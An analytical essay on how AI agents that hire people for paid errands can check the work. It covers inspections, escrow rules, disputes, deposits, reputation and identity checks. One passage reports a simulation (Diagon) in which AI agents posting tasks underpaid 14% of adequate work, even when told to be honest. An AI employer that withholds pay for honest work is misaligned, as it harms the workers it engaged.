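The second worker is also a stranger who wants to be paid for as little effort as possible. The visit might pay her $20 and cost her $12 in time and fares, but she can avoid that cost by staying at home and reporting that the parcel arrived. If 95% of deliveries are honest, her report will be right 95% of the time.

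Two inspectors who both stay at home will both report that everything is fine, so comparing their reports doesn't solve this. The employer could send inspectors to some deliveries that it knows have failed, and refuse to pay those who approve them. But to deter an inspector who will never work for it again, 60% of her visits would have to be to deliveries known to have failed ($12 divided by $20). If she also has $100 of future work to lose, 10% is enough. So it makes sense to use a few regular inspectors, even when the couriers are all strangers.

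An even cheaper check is to ask the inspector about something only a visitor could see, such as the name on the doorbell below the recipient's. The employer must already know the answer, and the inspector must not be able to look it up. A correct answer shows that she went, but not that she is telling the truth about the parcel.

An inspector may have a reason to lie. A courier who has sent a false photo would rather pay the inspector $10 than lose her own $40, and with the bribe the inspector gets $30 instead of $20. Olken raises this possibility about officials. If the monitors can be bribed, more monitoring may only move money from the people who steal to the people who are supposed to catch them.

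The natural response is to pay a reward for exposing fakes, which has to be more than $40 to outbid any bribe. This makes it expensive to bribe a stranger, but two workers who know each other can plan to collect the reward. The courier fakes the delivery for $2, her friend reports it, and they share the reward. An honest delivery would have earned the courier only $15 after her costs, so the pair makes more by staging a fake whenever the reward is above $17.

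It's better to prevent the courier and the inspector from finding each other. After the proof arrives, the employer can choose an inspector from another part of the city and not tell the courier who is coming or whether anyone is. These steps don't help if one person controls both accounts.

Adding checkers can also make each of them less careful. In the Indonesian experiment, Olken also invited hundreds of villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money and, in some villages, collected anonymous comments. On average, these measures had little effect. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the data and found that the measures substantially reduced the missing money in villages where no audit was planned, but that the effect disappeared where one was. They argue that credible monitoring from above can undermine citizens' own efforts.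 Paid inspectors may react differently from villagers, who were giving up an evening, but an AI employer has no obvious reason to tell an inspector that others will check the same job.

The chain of checks has to end with a person who bears the loss. If an agent handles 1,000 deliveries, sends inspectors to 100 and asks its deployer to verify ten of those visits, the deployer has to make ten phone calls, which most businesses can manage. An agent whose deployer never checks anything has no such person to end the chain.

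The call centre experiment in *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* covered more than 80 workers and 6,500 calls to donors. Paying workers according to how they ranked against each other raised output compared with a fixed wage, but it also caused considerable cheating and sabotage. An AI employer that offers a bonus to the fastest of five couriers should expect some of them to cut corners, and perhaps to report the others.

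### Do people cheat a machine more readily?

All of those employers were human. If workers feel less guilty about cheating software, an AI employer will need better checks than a human employer would for the same job.

The best-known test appears in *Honesty in the Digital Age* (Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal, 2022), which reports two experiments with 848 people. Participants flipped coins and reported the results, which determined whether they won money. Some reported to a person by video call or chat, and others to an automated system. Researchers can't see the flips in experiments of this kind, so they estimate cheating from how far a group's reports exceed what chance would produce.

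Cohn's account for the University of Michigan School of Information puts the cheating rate at 9% with a person and 22% with a bot. Blatant cheating, meaning a claim of nine or ten successful flips out of ten, was more than three times as common with the bot. An honest person would get that many only about 1% of the time. The paper's summary says that people cheated about three times more with a machine, which presumably refers to a different measure than the 9% and 22%.

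Giving the machine human features didn't change how much participants cheated, so a friendly name and voice probably won't make people more honest with an AI employer. Cohn and colleagues think people cheat less in front of another person because they don't want to look like cheats, which would explain why participants were especially reluctant to report unlikely results to a human.

In the second experiment, dishonest participants preferred to deal with the machine when they could cheat. An employer known to be software may therefore attract more dishonest applicants, as well as tempting ordinary ones to cheat. This effect is hard to predict on RentAHuman. Workers could learn almost nothing from the platform's labels about who was hiring, but the site is advertised as a place where AI agents hire people, so some workers may assume their employer is software even when a person posted the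 job.

The effect would lower h, the term for the worker's conscience in the incentive condition. Suppose h is still $10 when the employer is human but only $4 when it is software (both numbers are guesses). To deter a one-off worker, the human employer would need to catch 37.5% of fakes and the AI employer 52.5%. That difference is large enough to matter, but the AI employer could make up for it with more inspections.

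Besides lying, a worker can take advantage of an employer that trusts her. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) studied this in nine experiments, using four classic games and a new one about returning favours. In these games, each player can cooperate or profit at the other's expense. Participants expected AI partners to be as cooperative as humans, according to the abstract reproduced in NOMIS Foundation's *Ophelia Deroy*. But they cooperated less with an AI than with a human, and they reported guilt about exploiting humans and none about exploiting AI agents.

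Participants held back cooperation only when they gained by doing so. So they weren't hostile to the machine, and a worker with nothing to gain probably won't harm an AI employer. But paying in advance is probably riskier for an AI employer than for a human client, because the worker's guilt may give a human client some protection, and an AI employer should expect less of it.

### Experiments that find no difference

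Both sets of results come from games in which nobody checked the participant's honesty or there was nothing to check. An errand with a photo and a possible inspection is more like the experiment in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025). Participants could lie for money, but a human or machine auditor might verify their report and punish a lie.

When the researchers explained the verification rules clearly, people cheated by about the same amount with either auditor. When the rules were ambiguous, they cheated significantly more with the machine. Also, fewer people lied a little, and more were either completely honest or claimed the maximum.

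If this holds for paid errands, an AI employer can largely make up for being a machine by stating its rules. It could write in the listing that it visits one job in ten and pays nothing for a fake. It shouldn't reveal which details it will ask about, since a cheat could prepare for them. The worst choice would be a vague warning that "AI may review your submission", which many companies would naturally write.

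*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* also cites earlier work in which people cheated less in front of a robot or an on-screen character than when they were alone, provided that it showed awareness of what was happening, even if it could not intervene. This seems to conflict with Cohn and colleagues' finding about human features, unless awareness matters and appearance doesn't. An agent can easily show awareness by sending a message such as "the post office shows that you collected the parcel at 2:25", which lets the worker know that the agent is comparing her story with the records.

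Some cooperation experiments also find that the label "AI" makes little difference. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) cites a preprint, *Bounded normative equivalence in human-AI cooperation* (2026), which reports that people's cooperation depended on how their group behaved, not on whether partners were labelled as human or AI. But those players received only anonymous feedback about the group as a whole, so unlike a courier working for an AI agent, they couldn't single out the machine and exploit it.

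The same paper cites a study of AI agents built on language models. According to the study's title, these agents "overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly" but not when acting selfishly or altruistically. This agrees with Karpus and colleagues on generous machines, and it suggests that an AI employer would gain more from being strict and paying promptly than from being nice.

None of these experiments involved an errand. The participants risked small sums in a study, and lying about a coin flip takes no effort and saves none. A courier who lies can save herself an afternoon of work, which is a stronger temptation. She may also picture the deployer, or a company with lawyers, behind the agent, and that might make her more honest. It seems reasonable to assume that people will be somewhat less honest with an AI employer, but the factor of two or three from the coin flips shouldn't be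 used for budgeting.

### Being watched by software

Workers can also respond to monitoring by refusing the job, doing it grudgingly or looking for ways round the checks. Experiments have had conflicting results on whether software provokes these responses more than a human supervisor does.

Raveendhran and Fast (*Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, 2021) ran five experiments and found that people accepted tracking more readily when only technology was involved. They worried less about negative judgment and so felt freer. Schlund and Zitek (2024) reported the opposite: people under algorithmic surveillance felt they had less autonomy than people under human surveillance, and resisted more.

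The purpose of the monitoring may explain part of the disagreement. Raveendhran and Fast suggest that people mind tracking less when it feels like feedback than when it feels like control. Zitek likewise says employees welcome tools that help them improve but object when software seems to judge them directly from the data, with no chance to explain. An AI employer that decides from a photo whether to pay a worker $40 is evaluating the worker, so Schlund and Zitek's result probably applies better here. The same distinction would also explain some of the hostility to Luna's use of its security camera.

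People may find it easier to be watched by software because it doesn't judge them, which is also a likely reason they lie to it more, as in the coin flips. An employer therefore can't count on software to make workers comfortable with being monitored and also ashamed to lie.

The people in this research most like RentAHuman's workers are the 435 European crowdworkers surveyed for *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden, 2025). Crowdworkers do small paid tasks online. Van Zoonen and colleagues studied when these workers comply with algorithmic surveillance, change their behaviour or resist. They argue that much depends on "decontextualization", where the system judges data about the work without the circumstances that would explain it. The study used three rounds of questionnaires, so it records what workers said about their own behaviour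 and can't show that changing the system would change how they behave.

Still, the remedy takes so little effort that it is worth trying without better evidence. Before the agent rejects a photo, it can tell the worker what seems to be wrong and ask what happened. An honest courier can then explain that the recipient's building has two doors and she used the back one, and the agent can check this with the recipient.

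## Escrow, and who decides whether the work was done

Suppose the courier explains that she used the back door, but the AI employer still doubts her photo. Somebody has to decide what happens to the $40. Whoever has the money has little reason to give it up, so it helps if neither side has it yet.

In escrow, the holder of the payment may release it to the worker only when a stated condition is met, and may return it to the employer only under other stated conditions. The holder can be a bank, a platform, or a *smart contract*, a program on a blockchain that moves money by rules fixed in advance. If the employer can take the money back at will, the worker has no real protection, whoever holds it.

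Several other arrangements are easy to confuse with escrow:

- An advance goes to the worker before she does the job, and she can spend it or disappear with it.
- A milestone payment covers one stage, such as $15 for collecting the parcel and $25 for delivering it. Each part can sit in escrow until the worker finishes that stage.
- A worker's deposit is her own money, which she loses if she breaks the rules.
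- Insurance pays for a loss out of premiums that many customers have paid. Escrow adds no money, so it can't replace a lost parcel.

Escrow stops a worker from leaving with the $40, but somebody still has to judge whether she delivered the parcel. The job of checking the work passes from the employer to an *adjudicator*, whoever decides in a dispute whether the worker met the condition for payment.

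The escrow holder often refuses to decide whether the work was done. A clause from freelancing agreements in Law Insider, a database of contract language, lets an escrow holder with conflicting instructions do nothing until both sides agree in writing or an arbitrator or court decides. Dee S (2024), a client of the freelancing site Upwork, complained on its forum that a freelancer hadn't done the job. The post quoted Upwork's mediation team, which had replied that the company had to stay neutral as escrow agent and that its release conditions didn't allow it to judge the quality or completeness of work. For a $40 errand, waiting for a court could mean that nobody ever gets the money.

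Sometimes the employer can choose a condition that needs less judgment. It could send the recipient a six-digit code to read out once she has the parcel, and set the program to pay when the courier types that code in. The recipient then decides whether the delivery was made, which takes her a few seconds, and she has no stake in the $40. This works badly if she is out, or if she gives the code away before looking inside the box.

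### From funding to payment

An escrowed parcel job passes through some of these states:

- Funded. The holder has the $40.
- Accepted. The AI employer has chosen a courier and she has agreed to the terms. Until then she has no claim to the money.
- Proof submitted. She has uploaded her photo.
- Approved. The employer accepts the proof and the holder pays her.
- Rejected. The employer refuses the proof. Depending on the rules, she can try again, appeal, or get nothing.
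- Disputed. One side has objected, and the holder freezes the money until the adjudicator decides.
- Timed out. Somebody failed to act before a deadline, and the holder applies a default.

Escrow rules should cover a failure to respond by either side. If the worker never sends proof, the money should normally go back to the employer. TinyHumans, for example, lets the client claim a refund after a missed deadline. If the worker sends proof and the employer doesn't answer, most services whose rules are available pay the worker. Moltlaunch's *Task lifecycle*, which covers a marketplace for hiring AI agents, gives the client 24 hours after submission before the escrow pays out. Implexa's instructions for another marketplace, Clawhand, allow seven days.

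Human employers used the same default for years on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a market for small online tasks. They set an auto-approval delay, and AWS's *Approving and rejecting work* advised them to keep it short so that workers wouldn't wait too long for their pay.

The default determines who bears the loss when the employer doesn't respond. Suppose the AI employer fails to respond to 20% of submissions, perhaps because it has crashed or run out of budget. When it does respond, it catches 90% of fakes and wrongly rejects 5% of honest work. With the costs assumed earlier for the $40 errand, a one-off worker can expect the following.

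| If the employer doesn't respond | Honest worker's average gain | Cheat's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow pays the worker | $13.40 | $9.20 |
| Escrow refunds the employer | $5.40 | $1.20 |

Honest work leaves a local worker $4.20 better off than cheating under either rule, so the default doesn't affect whether they deliver the parcel or fake the delivery. It does change how much honest workers and cheats earn at the employer's expense. Paying when the employer says nothing also attracts people who live too far away to do the job and can only send fakes, because they can now expect to make an average of $9.20 per attempt.

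Refunding the employer when it doesn't respond has a worse flaw, because an employer can keep its $40 by ignoring the photo. If the worker is paid by default instead, the employer has to reject the photo openly, and the worker can then challenge the rejection. This default should be easier for an AI employer to handle than for a busy person, since software can check a photo within seconds. The AI should still have a timer that alerts the deployer when a submission has gone unanswered.

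### What RentAHuman promises

The fullest account of RentAHuman's escrow terms is in the instructions it publishes with version 1.12.0 of its MCP software. They describe a "personal bounty", in which an agent hires one particular person and sets a price, a deadline and completion criteria. On a standard account, the platform sends back a link to a payment page, and the money goes into escrow.

In the company's example, an agent offers $200 for a set of product photos due on 1 April. If the agent does nothing, the platform pays the photographer on 3 April. The copy of RentAHuman's instructions for agents on Open Skill Index includes the same two-day rule.

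The countdown to automatic payment starts at the deadline, whereas Moltlaunch's starts at submission. A courier who delivers a week early could therefore wait nine days for payment if the agent never responds. The example also shows no requirement that the courier send proof before the automatic payment. The platform may well check for proof, but a cautious agent should dispute a no-show within two days of the deadline.

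To open a dispute, the agent picks a category, such as poor quality, and describes the fault. In the example, the photos were 800 pixels wide when the criteria asked for at least 3,000. The platform then freezes the money, and an administrator reviews and resolves the case. The instructions set no time limit for the review and no standard of proof. They also present the dispute tool as the employer's and don't explain how a worker would use it.

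Two of the other terms weaken the worker's position. Enterprise accounts pay only after confirming that the work is complete, so no money is held in escrow while the worker does the job. For some photo, video and document jobs, people upload their files instead of applying, so they hand over finished work before anyone has agreed to hire them.

All these terms describe what the platform undertakes to do. They aren't evidence of how often it pays, or of how its administrators decide.

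### The AI employer as judge

The simplest option is to let the AI employer decide. It has the most information about the task and can decide at almost no cost, but it saves $40 whenever it rejects a job that was done honestly.

Mechanical Turk worked this way with human employers. Requesters had 30 days to decide whether to approve a task, and Amazon told workers that it did not determine whether or when a task was approved. Workers with questions could contact the requester. Amazon closed the service on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs*.

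The best evidence on how AI employers would use this power comes from *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026), which simulated a market of 25 AI agents that hired one another for tasks such as data analysis and document editing. The agents ran on five fairly small models. The agent that posted a task inspected the result without seeing its true score, then chose to pay between 50% and 100% of the agreed price.

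Liu and colleagues counted work as adequate if it scored at least 0.5 out of 1, and as underpaid if the contractor received less than 95% of the agreed price. The posters underpaid 14% of the adequate work. They could recognise excellent work and obvious failures, but the correlation between quality and payment was only 0.16 for work that scored between 0 and 0.5.

Some of this was surely poor judgment rather than greed, but the experiment can't fully separate the two. Telling the agents to be honest or collaborative did not consistently reduce the problem. Posters that paid a larger share of the agreed price tended to finish richer (a correlation of 0.44), which suggests they could gain from a reputation for fairness, though richer agents may have been better able to pay.

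The contractors in the simulation were also AI agents, and they kept trading with the same partners. A person who does one errand has much less power to punish a stingy employer. The guarantee of half the price would protect her, but it affects her incentives in the same way as paying half in advance. On the parcel job, therefore, even a perfect checker couldn't keep a one-off worker honest.

### Handing the decision to someone else

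When an AI agent rejects a worker's submission on KlawWorker, the worker can ask for a human review. Platform staff, who have no direct stake in a single $40 payment, look at the requirements, the work and the messages. They can pay the worker, return the money to escrow or split it, and their decision is final.

If a review takes 20 minutes and staff cost $30 an hour (both guesses), each review costs $10, a quarter of the price of the errand. The platform can afford that for a few disputes but not for every job. Staff also start with the same photo the employer had, and they will judge the work better only if they phone the recipient or ask for new evidence. RentAHuman is also not entirely neutral, because it has far more applicants than jobs and so has a commercial reason to keep employers happy.

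Escrow on a blockchain can still require workers to trust the staff who run it. In Moltlaunch's contract, only an administrator can resolve a dispute. HUMAN Protocol's *Escrow.sol*, which describes an escrow contract for paying human workers, lists an administrator who, to prevent abuse, can perform every action on the contract.

A jury of token holders is meant to avoid relying on one administrator. In a typical design, people lock up cryptocurrency for the chance to serve, a program picks a few of them at random, and they vote on the evidence. Those who vote with the majority earn a fee, and the rest lose part of what they locked up. Jurors earn nothing extra for checking the work in person. Because they are rewarded for agreeing with one another, they reach the truth only if each expects the others to vote for it.

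Paying jurors to agree with the majority may also make them cheap to bribe. Suppose each of three jurors earns $2 for siding with the majority and loses $2 otherwise. A courier who faked the delivery promises $5 to any juror who votes "delivered" and ends up in the minority. If the other two vote "delivered", a juror does better by joining them. If they both vote "not delivered", she makes $3 by disagreeing, after losing $2 and collecting the $5 bribe, but only $2 by agreeing. If they split, she is in the majority either way and earns $2.

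So voting "delivered" never leaves a juror worse off. If all three jurors reason this way, the courier wins and pays no bribe. She does need to make her promise of a bribe credible, such as by locking the money in a smart contract of her own, and honest jurors may still refuse. But cryptocurrency developers have known about this kind of bribe for years, and a $40 errand can't support a jury large and well paid enough to make it expensive.

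An optimistic rule pays the worker unless somebody objects within a set time. The automatic payments at Moltlaunch and Clawhand work like this. The rule saves money because nobody has to judge an uncontested job, but its detection rate can't exceed the chance that someone notices a fake and objects in time.

The length of the window therefore matters. Abbababa's *Terms Summary (Plain Language)*, from a marketplace for AI agents' services, allows one hour after delivery to object. With that limit, a recipient who comes home at six can't contest a parcel that supposedly arrived at two. Seven days would suit the parcel job better, but an honest courier might wait a week for her money unless the employer approved it sooner. An optimistic rule also needs a separate adjudicator for disputed cases.

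At Abbababa, that adjudicator is an AI. A project in a hackathon run by Chainlink, a company that connects blockchains to outside data, uses a panel instead. Several independent computers each have a language model judge the work, and their verdicts must agree before the escrow pays. The workers in this project are AI agents too.

Agreement among the computers protects against a dishonest operator who changes the verdict on one of them. It protects much less against a photo that fools the model, because separate computers running similar models may all make the same mistake. If three models each had the error rates that GPT-6 Astra showed on work photos, and their errors were independent, a majority vote would raise the detection rate from 88% to 96% and lower the false rejection rate from 32% to 24%. If they always made the same errors, the panel would be no better than one model and would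 cost three times as much.

People have started to write common rules for such arrangements. *VCAP* (2026) is a draft protocol posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It is meant to standardise how one agent puts payment for another in escrow, how a separate verification engine confirms delivery, and how that confirmation triggers payment. Disputes and timeouts go to human review. The draft expired in September 2026, and it covers agents that hire other agents, where the product is often a file that software can inspect. A common format would make it easier to switch adjudicators, but it wouldn't help them inspect physical goods such as a parcel.

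There seems to be no public record of how often adjudicators for AI employers decide wrongly or take bribes, so the comparison rests on their incentives. For a $40 errand, the best arrangement is probably to let the recipient's code trigger payment, pay the courier if the employer ignores her proof, and have a person at the platform decide the few remaining cases.

### Workers who go unpaid

Escrow protects a worker only from the moment the employer accepts her. Before then, the employer can let applicants do the task as part of applying and never accept any of them, which Mehta and Deshkumar call "engage-then-ghost". This happened in their own test job, which was to follow an Instagram page.

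They believe ghosting is widespread, because 35 of the 37 bounties marked "completed" had no position filled. This is consistent with ghosting but doesn't prove it. Requesters can close a bounty by hand, so some may have given up, hired someone through a direct booking or paid outside the platform. The counter of filled positions may also have been unreliable. The only confirmed case of unpaid work in the study is their own.

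The study's totals don't agree either. Mehta and Deshkumar give 50,953 applications in the text and 29,953 in a table. The difference of exactly 21,000 looks like a typing error, and the table's figures for each channel add up to the lower number. Their count of 295 filled places is 2.4% of those on offer, three times the 0.8% in the table. Whichever figures are right, there were about 100 or more applications for each filled place. But most applicants presumably did no work, so we can't tell from these numbers how many people worked without pay.

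WIRED's Reece Rogers had little luck on the site either. He "didn't make a single cent", according to the headline of his article as it ran in Ars Technica, *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). *There was a request for sex, but that's not my field* (2026), an article on the technology site devby.io, retells how he asked for $20 an hour, then $5, and nobody hired him. He applied to review a podcast for $10 and got no reply. He also took a taxi to collect flyers he was supposed to put up, but there were none at the pickup point.

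No employer refused to pay Rogers for a job he had finished. He lost time and a taxi fare, which escrow would not have covered because it holds only the price of the job. Before sending someone across town, an AI employer should check that the flyers are there. It could also put a small payment for a wasted trip in escrow alongside the main one.

devby.io also interviewed a user it calls Catherine, who paid $9.99 for verification. Her first task offered $50 for downloading a game through a referral link, but her antivirus program warned her about the file and she refused to go on. She then received the same offer from an account with another name. If the file was malicious, her computer was the target and the $50 was bait, so escrow would have made the offer more convincing without making it any safer.

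An approved payment still has to reach the worker. Rogers kept getting an error when he tried to add a bank account, and the site suggested a cryptocurrency wallet instead. The lawyer who wrote JURIST's commentary signed up from Iran, and the site told him that bounties weren't available in his country.

Some of this is easy to fix. Mehta and Deshkumar recommend locking the escrow so that, once people have applied, a requester can't close the task without paying or formally rejecting them. BNTY, a bounty site that pays in cryptocurrency, similarly refunds a requester only when no submissions are waiting for review. A requester could still reject everything unfairly, but could no longer get free work just by doing nothing.

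### Deposits from workers

If workers also put up money of their own, they have more to lose by cheating. With a deposit *b*, which the worker gets back unless the employer rejects her proof, the incentive condition becomes

(d − r)(w + V + b) ≥ e − f.

A dollar of deposit deters cheating exactly as much as a dollar of future work. For a one-off worker (V = 0) with a $20 deposit, the condition is (d − 0.05) × 60 ≥ 23, so the employer needs to catch at least 43.3% of fakes, compared with 62.5% without a deposit.

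| Deposit | Detection rate needed (5% false rejections) | Honest worker's average gain, 5% false rejections | Honest worker's average gain, 32% false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | $13 | $2.20 |
| $20 | 43.3% | $12 | −$4.20 |
| $60 | 28% | $10 | −$17 |

A deposit therefore helps only if the checker is accurate. GPT-6 Astra wrongly rejected 32% of photos of properly done work. At that rate, even a $7 deposit would make an honest courier lose money on the errand, on average.

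AI Agent Store's *Claw Earn Agent API Reference* describes a marketplace that takes deposits from both human and AI workers. A new worker deposits 30% on her first task, 20% on each of the next two, and normally 10% after that. If these are shares of the price, she deposits $12 on her first $40 job and eventually $4. The employer would need to catch 49% of fakes on the first job, and 57% once the deposit falls to $4 if her record were worth nothing to her. A record worth $8 to her would make up for the smaller deposit, so it is reasonable to lower the deposit as she builds a record.

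If the AI employer judges the work and also keeps forfeited deposits, it gains $60 rather than $40 by rejecting an honest job. The deposit could instead go to a charity or pay for the review.

### Deposits from both sides

An employer's deposit can discourage false rejections. Suppose a reviewer decides correctly with probability *a*, and whichever side loses the dispute forfeits its deposit. An employer that dishonestly rejects good work saves the $40 if the reviewer gets it wrong, and loses its deposit *c* if the reviewer gets it right. When the worker always appeals, dishonesty doesn't pay if

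c > w(1 − a) / a.

If the reviewer is right 80% of the time, a deposit of just over $10 from the employer is enough. The same deposit from the worker would stop her from appealing when she knows her proof was false. But if only half of cheated workers appeal, the employer's deposit has to be above $60. An appeal should therefore take one tap and cost an honest worker nothing.

Another version has no reviewer. Each side puts up $20 in addition to the $40 payment, and if they can't agree, the program destroys all the money. An employer that has received honest proof loses $40 by approving it and $60 by refusing, so it has no reason to cheat the worker. But the employer also loses less by approving false proof, so a courier who expects it to give in can send a fake. An AI agent has an advantage over a human employer here, because its deployer can bind it to a rule that rejects a detected fake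 even at a loss. This deters fakes only if the worker knows about the rule and believes it. The arrangement also punishes honest mistakes severely, since a blurred photo could cost both sides all the money they put in.

Many workers would refuse any deposit, and poor workers have the most reason to. Someone with $15 in her account can't put up $20, however honest she is. Someone who can just afford it may need the money for food before the employer approves her work. She also has to trust an employer she can't identify to return the deposit, on a kind of site where people have reported working without being paid or paying and getting nothing. A deposit requirement would therefore partly select for workers with savings, and an AI employer might lose good couriers to human clients who don't ask for one.

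Combining a deposit with an advance doesn't solve this. If the courier needs $20 from the employer to pay a customs charge, she probably doesn't have $20 to put up as security. The AI employer would do better to pay the post office directly, if the post office accepts that.

A regular worker could build up a deposit gradually, with the platform holding back $2 from each of her first ten jobs and returning the $20 when she leaves. She wouldn't need the money upfront, but the deposit would offer no protection against a stranger on her first job.

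## Reputation scores and the problem of knowing who the worker is

A worker with a good record has future work (the V in the incentive condition) to lose, even if she can't afford a deposit. The record also helps an employer choose among applicants.

A record that helps an agent choose workers may not deter them from cheating. An agent's secret notes on couriers don't deter a courier who doesn't know about them. A courier with 200 good deliveries who is moving abroad next week looks like the safest choice, but she no longer cares what happens to her score.

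### How much future work outweighs a theft

The $60 value of a good record in the earlier examples was a guess. The value can also be estimated from the work a courier still expects to do. With 5% false rejections, an honest one-off courier gains an average of $13 from a $40 errand, after her time and fares. If one rejection would end her work on the platform, the value of her record, V, is roughly $13 times the number of errands she still expects to do. So $60 equals the value of four to five errands.

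| Errands still to come | V | Detection rate needed to deter a fake | Most she can lose by stealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 62.5% | $40 |
| 5 | $65 | 27% | $105 |
| 10 | $130 | 19% | $170 |
| 36 | $468 | 10% | $508 |

Stealing a $500 parcel is unprofitable for the worker only if she expects about 36 more errands, or eight months of work at one a week. This assumes that the employer always discovers the theft and that she values later income as much as cash today. If she needs money this week, the prospect of 36 errands may not deter her.

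A worker who is about to leave a platform is the hardest to deter, because V depends on future jobs and she has few left. Her score can still be high, since it reflects past jobs. The employer usually can't tell that she is about to leave, so it should not entrust a courier with ever more valuable parcels just because her score is high.

When a platform declines, a good reputation can lose value for all its workers at once. Amazon Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers on 30 July 2026. A worker with years of approved tasks still had an excellent record, but it was likely to bring her less work because no new customers would replace those who left.

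### Why honest newcomers pay for cheats

A worker who can drop a bad record and return under a new name loses little by being caught. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes how this easy re-entry affects everyone else.

In their model, strangers meet in random pairs each round, and each can cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, they get nothing. Everyone can see the full history of every name. In each round some players leave and newcomers replace them.

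With permanent names, cooperation is easy to sustain under the rule that everyone cooperates except with a player who broke the rule in the previous round. With free names the rule fails, because a cheater can collect her payoff of 2 and come back as a newcomer, with whom everyone cooperates. Players could threaten to stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheats, but then a single mistake would end cooperation for the whole population.

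The solution is to let established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who cooperate with them anyway. A player who changes names is treated as a newcomer again, so established players otherwise stay honest. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the average player loses about 5% of what full cooperation would bring.

Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better than one that puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Established players must be sufficiently better off than newcomers, or they would gain by cheating and starting again under a new name. An honest newcomer faces the same disadvantage because she can't prove that she isn't a returning cheat.

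Suppose 1,000 people sign up as couriers and 50 of them are cheats. If each cheat opens ten accounts in turn, each under a different name, the platform has 950 honest new accounts and 500 dishonest ones. The cheats are 5% of the people but hold about a third of the new accounts. An employer can therefore reasonably distrust new accounts even though nearly all the people who join are honest.

On an errand site, newcomers would probably pay their dues by accepting lower pay. If they earn $28 instead of $40 on each of their first five jobs, an established courier who changes her name gives up $60. But someone who plans to do only one errand risks $28 instead of $40, so the employer needs to catch 87% of that person's fakes instead of 62.5%. The honest newcomer's average gain also falls from $13 to $1.60. Holding back $12 from each of the first five payments as a deposit would be better, because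 it keeps the full $40 at stake.

Cui (2025) found that new workers on a large online labour platform bid low at first, then raised their bids once they had experience and public reviews. These low early bids seem to be something like dues, but they may reflect employers' uncertainty about a newcomer's skill rather than the ease with which workers can start again under a new name.

### When nearly everyone has five stars

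A bad record can deter cheating only if employers are willing to give bad ratings. In *Reputation Inflation* (2019), Filippas, Horton and Golden studied a large online market for remote work such as programming and data entry. The share of workers receiving a perfect five stars rose from 33% to 85% over six years.

Public ratings might have risen because the work improved, so the researchers looked for other measures of employer satisfaction. For ten months, the platform had also asked employers for a private rating that neither the worker nor future employers would see. The average private rating fell while the public ratings for the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% publicly gave four stars or more.

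Filippas and colleagues also trained a model to predict star ratings from the written comments in early reviews, then applied it to later ones. The comments had become more favourable, but much less so than the stars. They estimated that employers' lower standards accounted for more than half of the rise in star ratings. An earlier version, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), put this share at 35–45% or more, so the exact figure is uncertain.

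Some employers told the platform that they feared retaliation, and others didn't want to harm the worker. The platform then began showing future employers averages of the private ratings, grouped so that workers usually couldn't tell who had given which rating. The private ratings immediately began to rise, while the written comments hardly changed. Anonymity therefore wasn't enough to keep employers candid once their ratings could keep a worker from getting a job.

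When 85% of ratings are perfect, they help little in choosing a worker. A bad rating stands out more and so harms the worker more, but this makes employers more reluctant to give one, so a worker who cheats may be less likely to get one.

An AI employer doesn't have to worry about an angry reply, so it might rate workers more honestly than a person would. It might also be too lenient, as the AI shop manager Luna was with an employee who was late. Nobody seems to have measured how AI employers rate people. Instead of giving star ratings, AI employers could record facts that are harder to inflate, such as whether the recipient confirmed the delivery.

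### Watching the work instead of checking the record

Employers rely less on a worker's record when they can watch her work. In *Monitoring and the Cold Start Problem in Digital Platforms*, Liang, Hong and Gu (2025) studied a platform that introduced monitoring for projects paid by the hour but not for fixed-price ones. The "cold start" problem is that newcomers can't get work without a record, which they can build only by working.

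They compared how 3,118 hourly projects and 9,344 fixed-price projects changed after the monitoring began, so a change that affected both kinds equally, such as a general rise in the number of workers, would cancel out. Monitoring increased the number of bids on hourly projects by 27.8%, and most of the extra bids came from workers with no reputation on the platform. Employers' preference for experienced workers weakened, and labour costs fell by 19.5% on average.

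Liang and colleagues found no significant fall in project completion or ratings. The completion result is reassuring, but the ratings are weaker evidence that quality didn't fall, since employers often give high ratings to work they didn't like.

*IT-enabled Monitoring in the Gig Economy* (Liang, 2019), an earlier version of the research, identifies the platform as Freelancer and describes monitoring through screenshots and webcams. It found that monitoring made employers care less about workers' reputation for effort but had no significant effect on how much they cared about workers' reputation for capability. This fits the distinction between hidden action and hidden information, because a screenshot can show that someone is working but not whether she was the right person to hire.

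*Effectiveness of Reputation in Contracting for Customized Production* found that workers' ratings influenced hiring when employers paid for output, but not when they paid for inputs such as hours.

Live video could replace much of a courier's record for the parcel job, which takes little skill. It would do less to replace a plumber's record, because the AI employer may not know what good plumbing looks like. If monitoring attracts more applicants and lowers the price, it also reduces what a cheat has to lose. A 19.5% fall in price would bring the errand down to about $32. The employer would then have to catch 76% of a one-off worker's fakes, so monitoring would have to raise detection by more than 14 percentage points to leave the employer better protected against cheating.

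Liang found that women avoided monitored jobs more than men did, and that introducing monitoring widened the wage gap between them.

### What an identity check can establish

Identity checks are meant to tie a record to one person, but they differ in what they prove.

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Email or phone number | Someone controls it | Whether she has others |
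| Identity document | The document appears valid | Whether its owner uses the account |
| Live face matched to the document | The owner was present for the check | Who does the job later |
| Proof of personhood | Each person gets only one identifier | Her name and skills, and who does the job later |

The word "verified" can refer to any of these. Upwork's *Trust and safety for clients* describes a badge that requires a document review and a video call. Under TaskRabbit's terms, as copied in ConductAtlas' *TaskRabbit Terms of Service* (2026), words such as "vetted" and "background checked" mean only that a worker completed a registration process or met certain criteria. KlawWorker lets AI employers choose among three levels: an email check, a check that the worker is a live person, and a government identity document.

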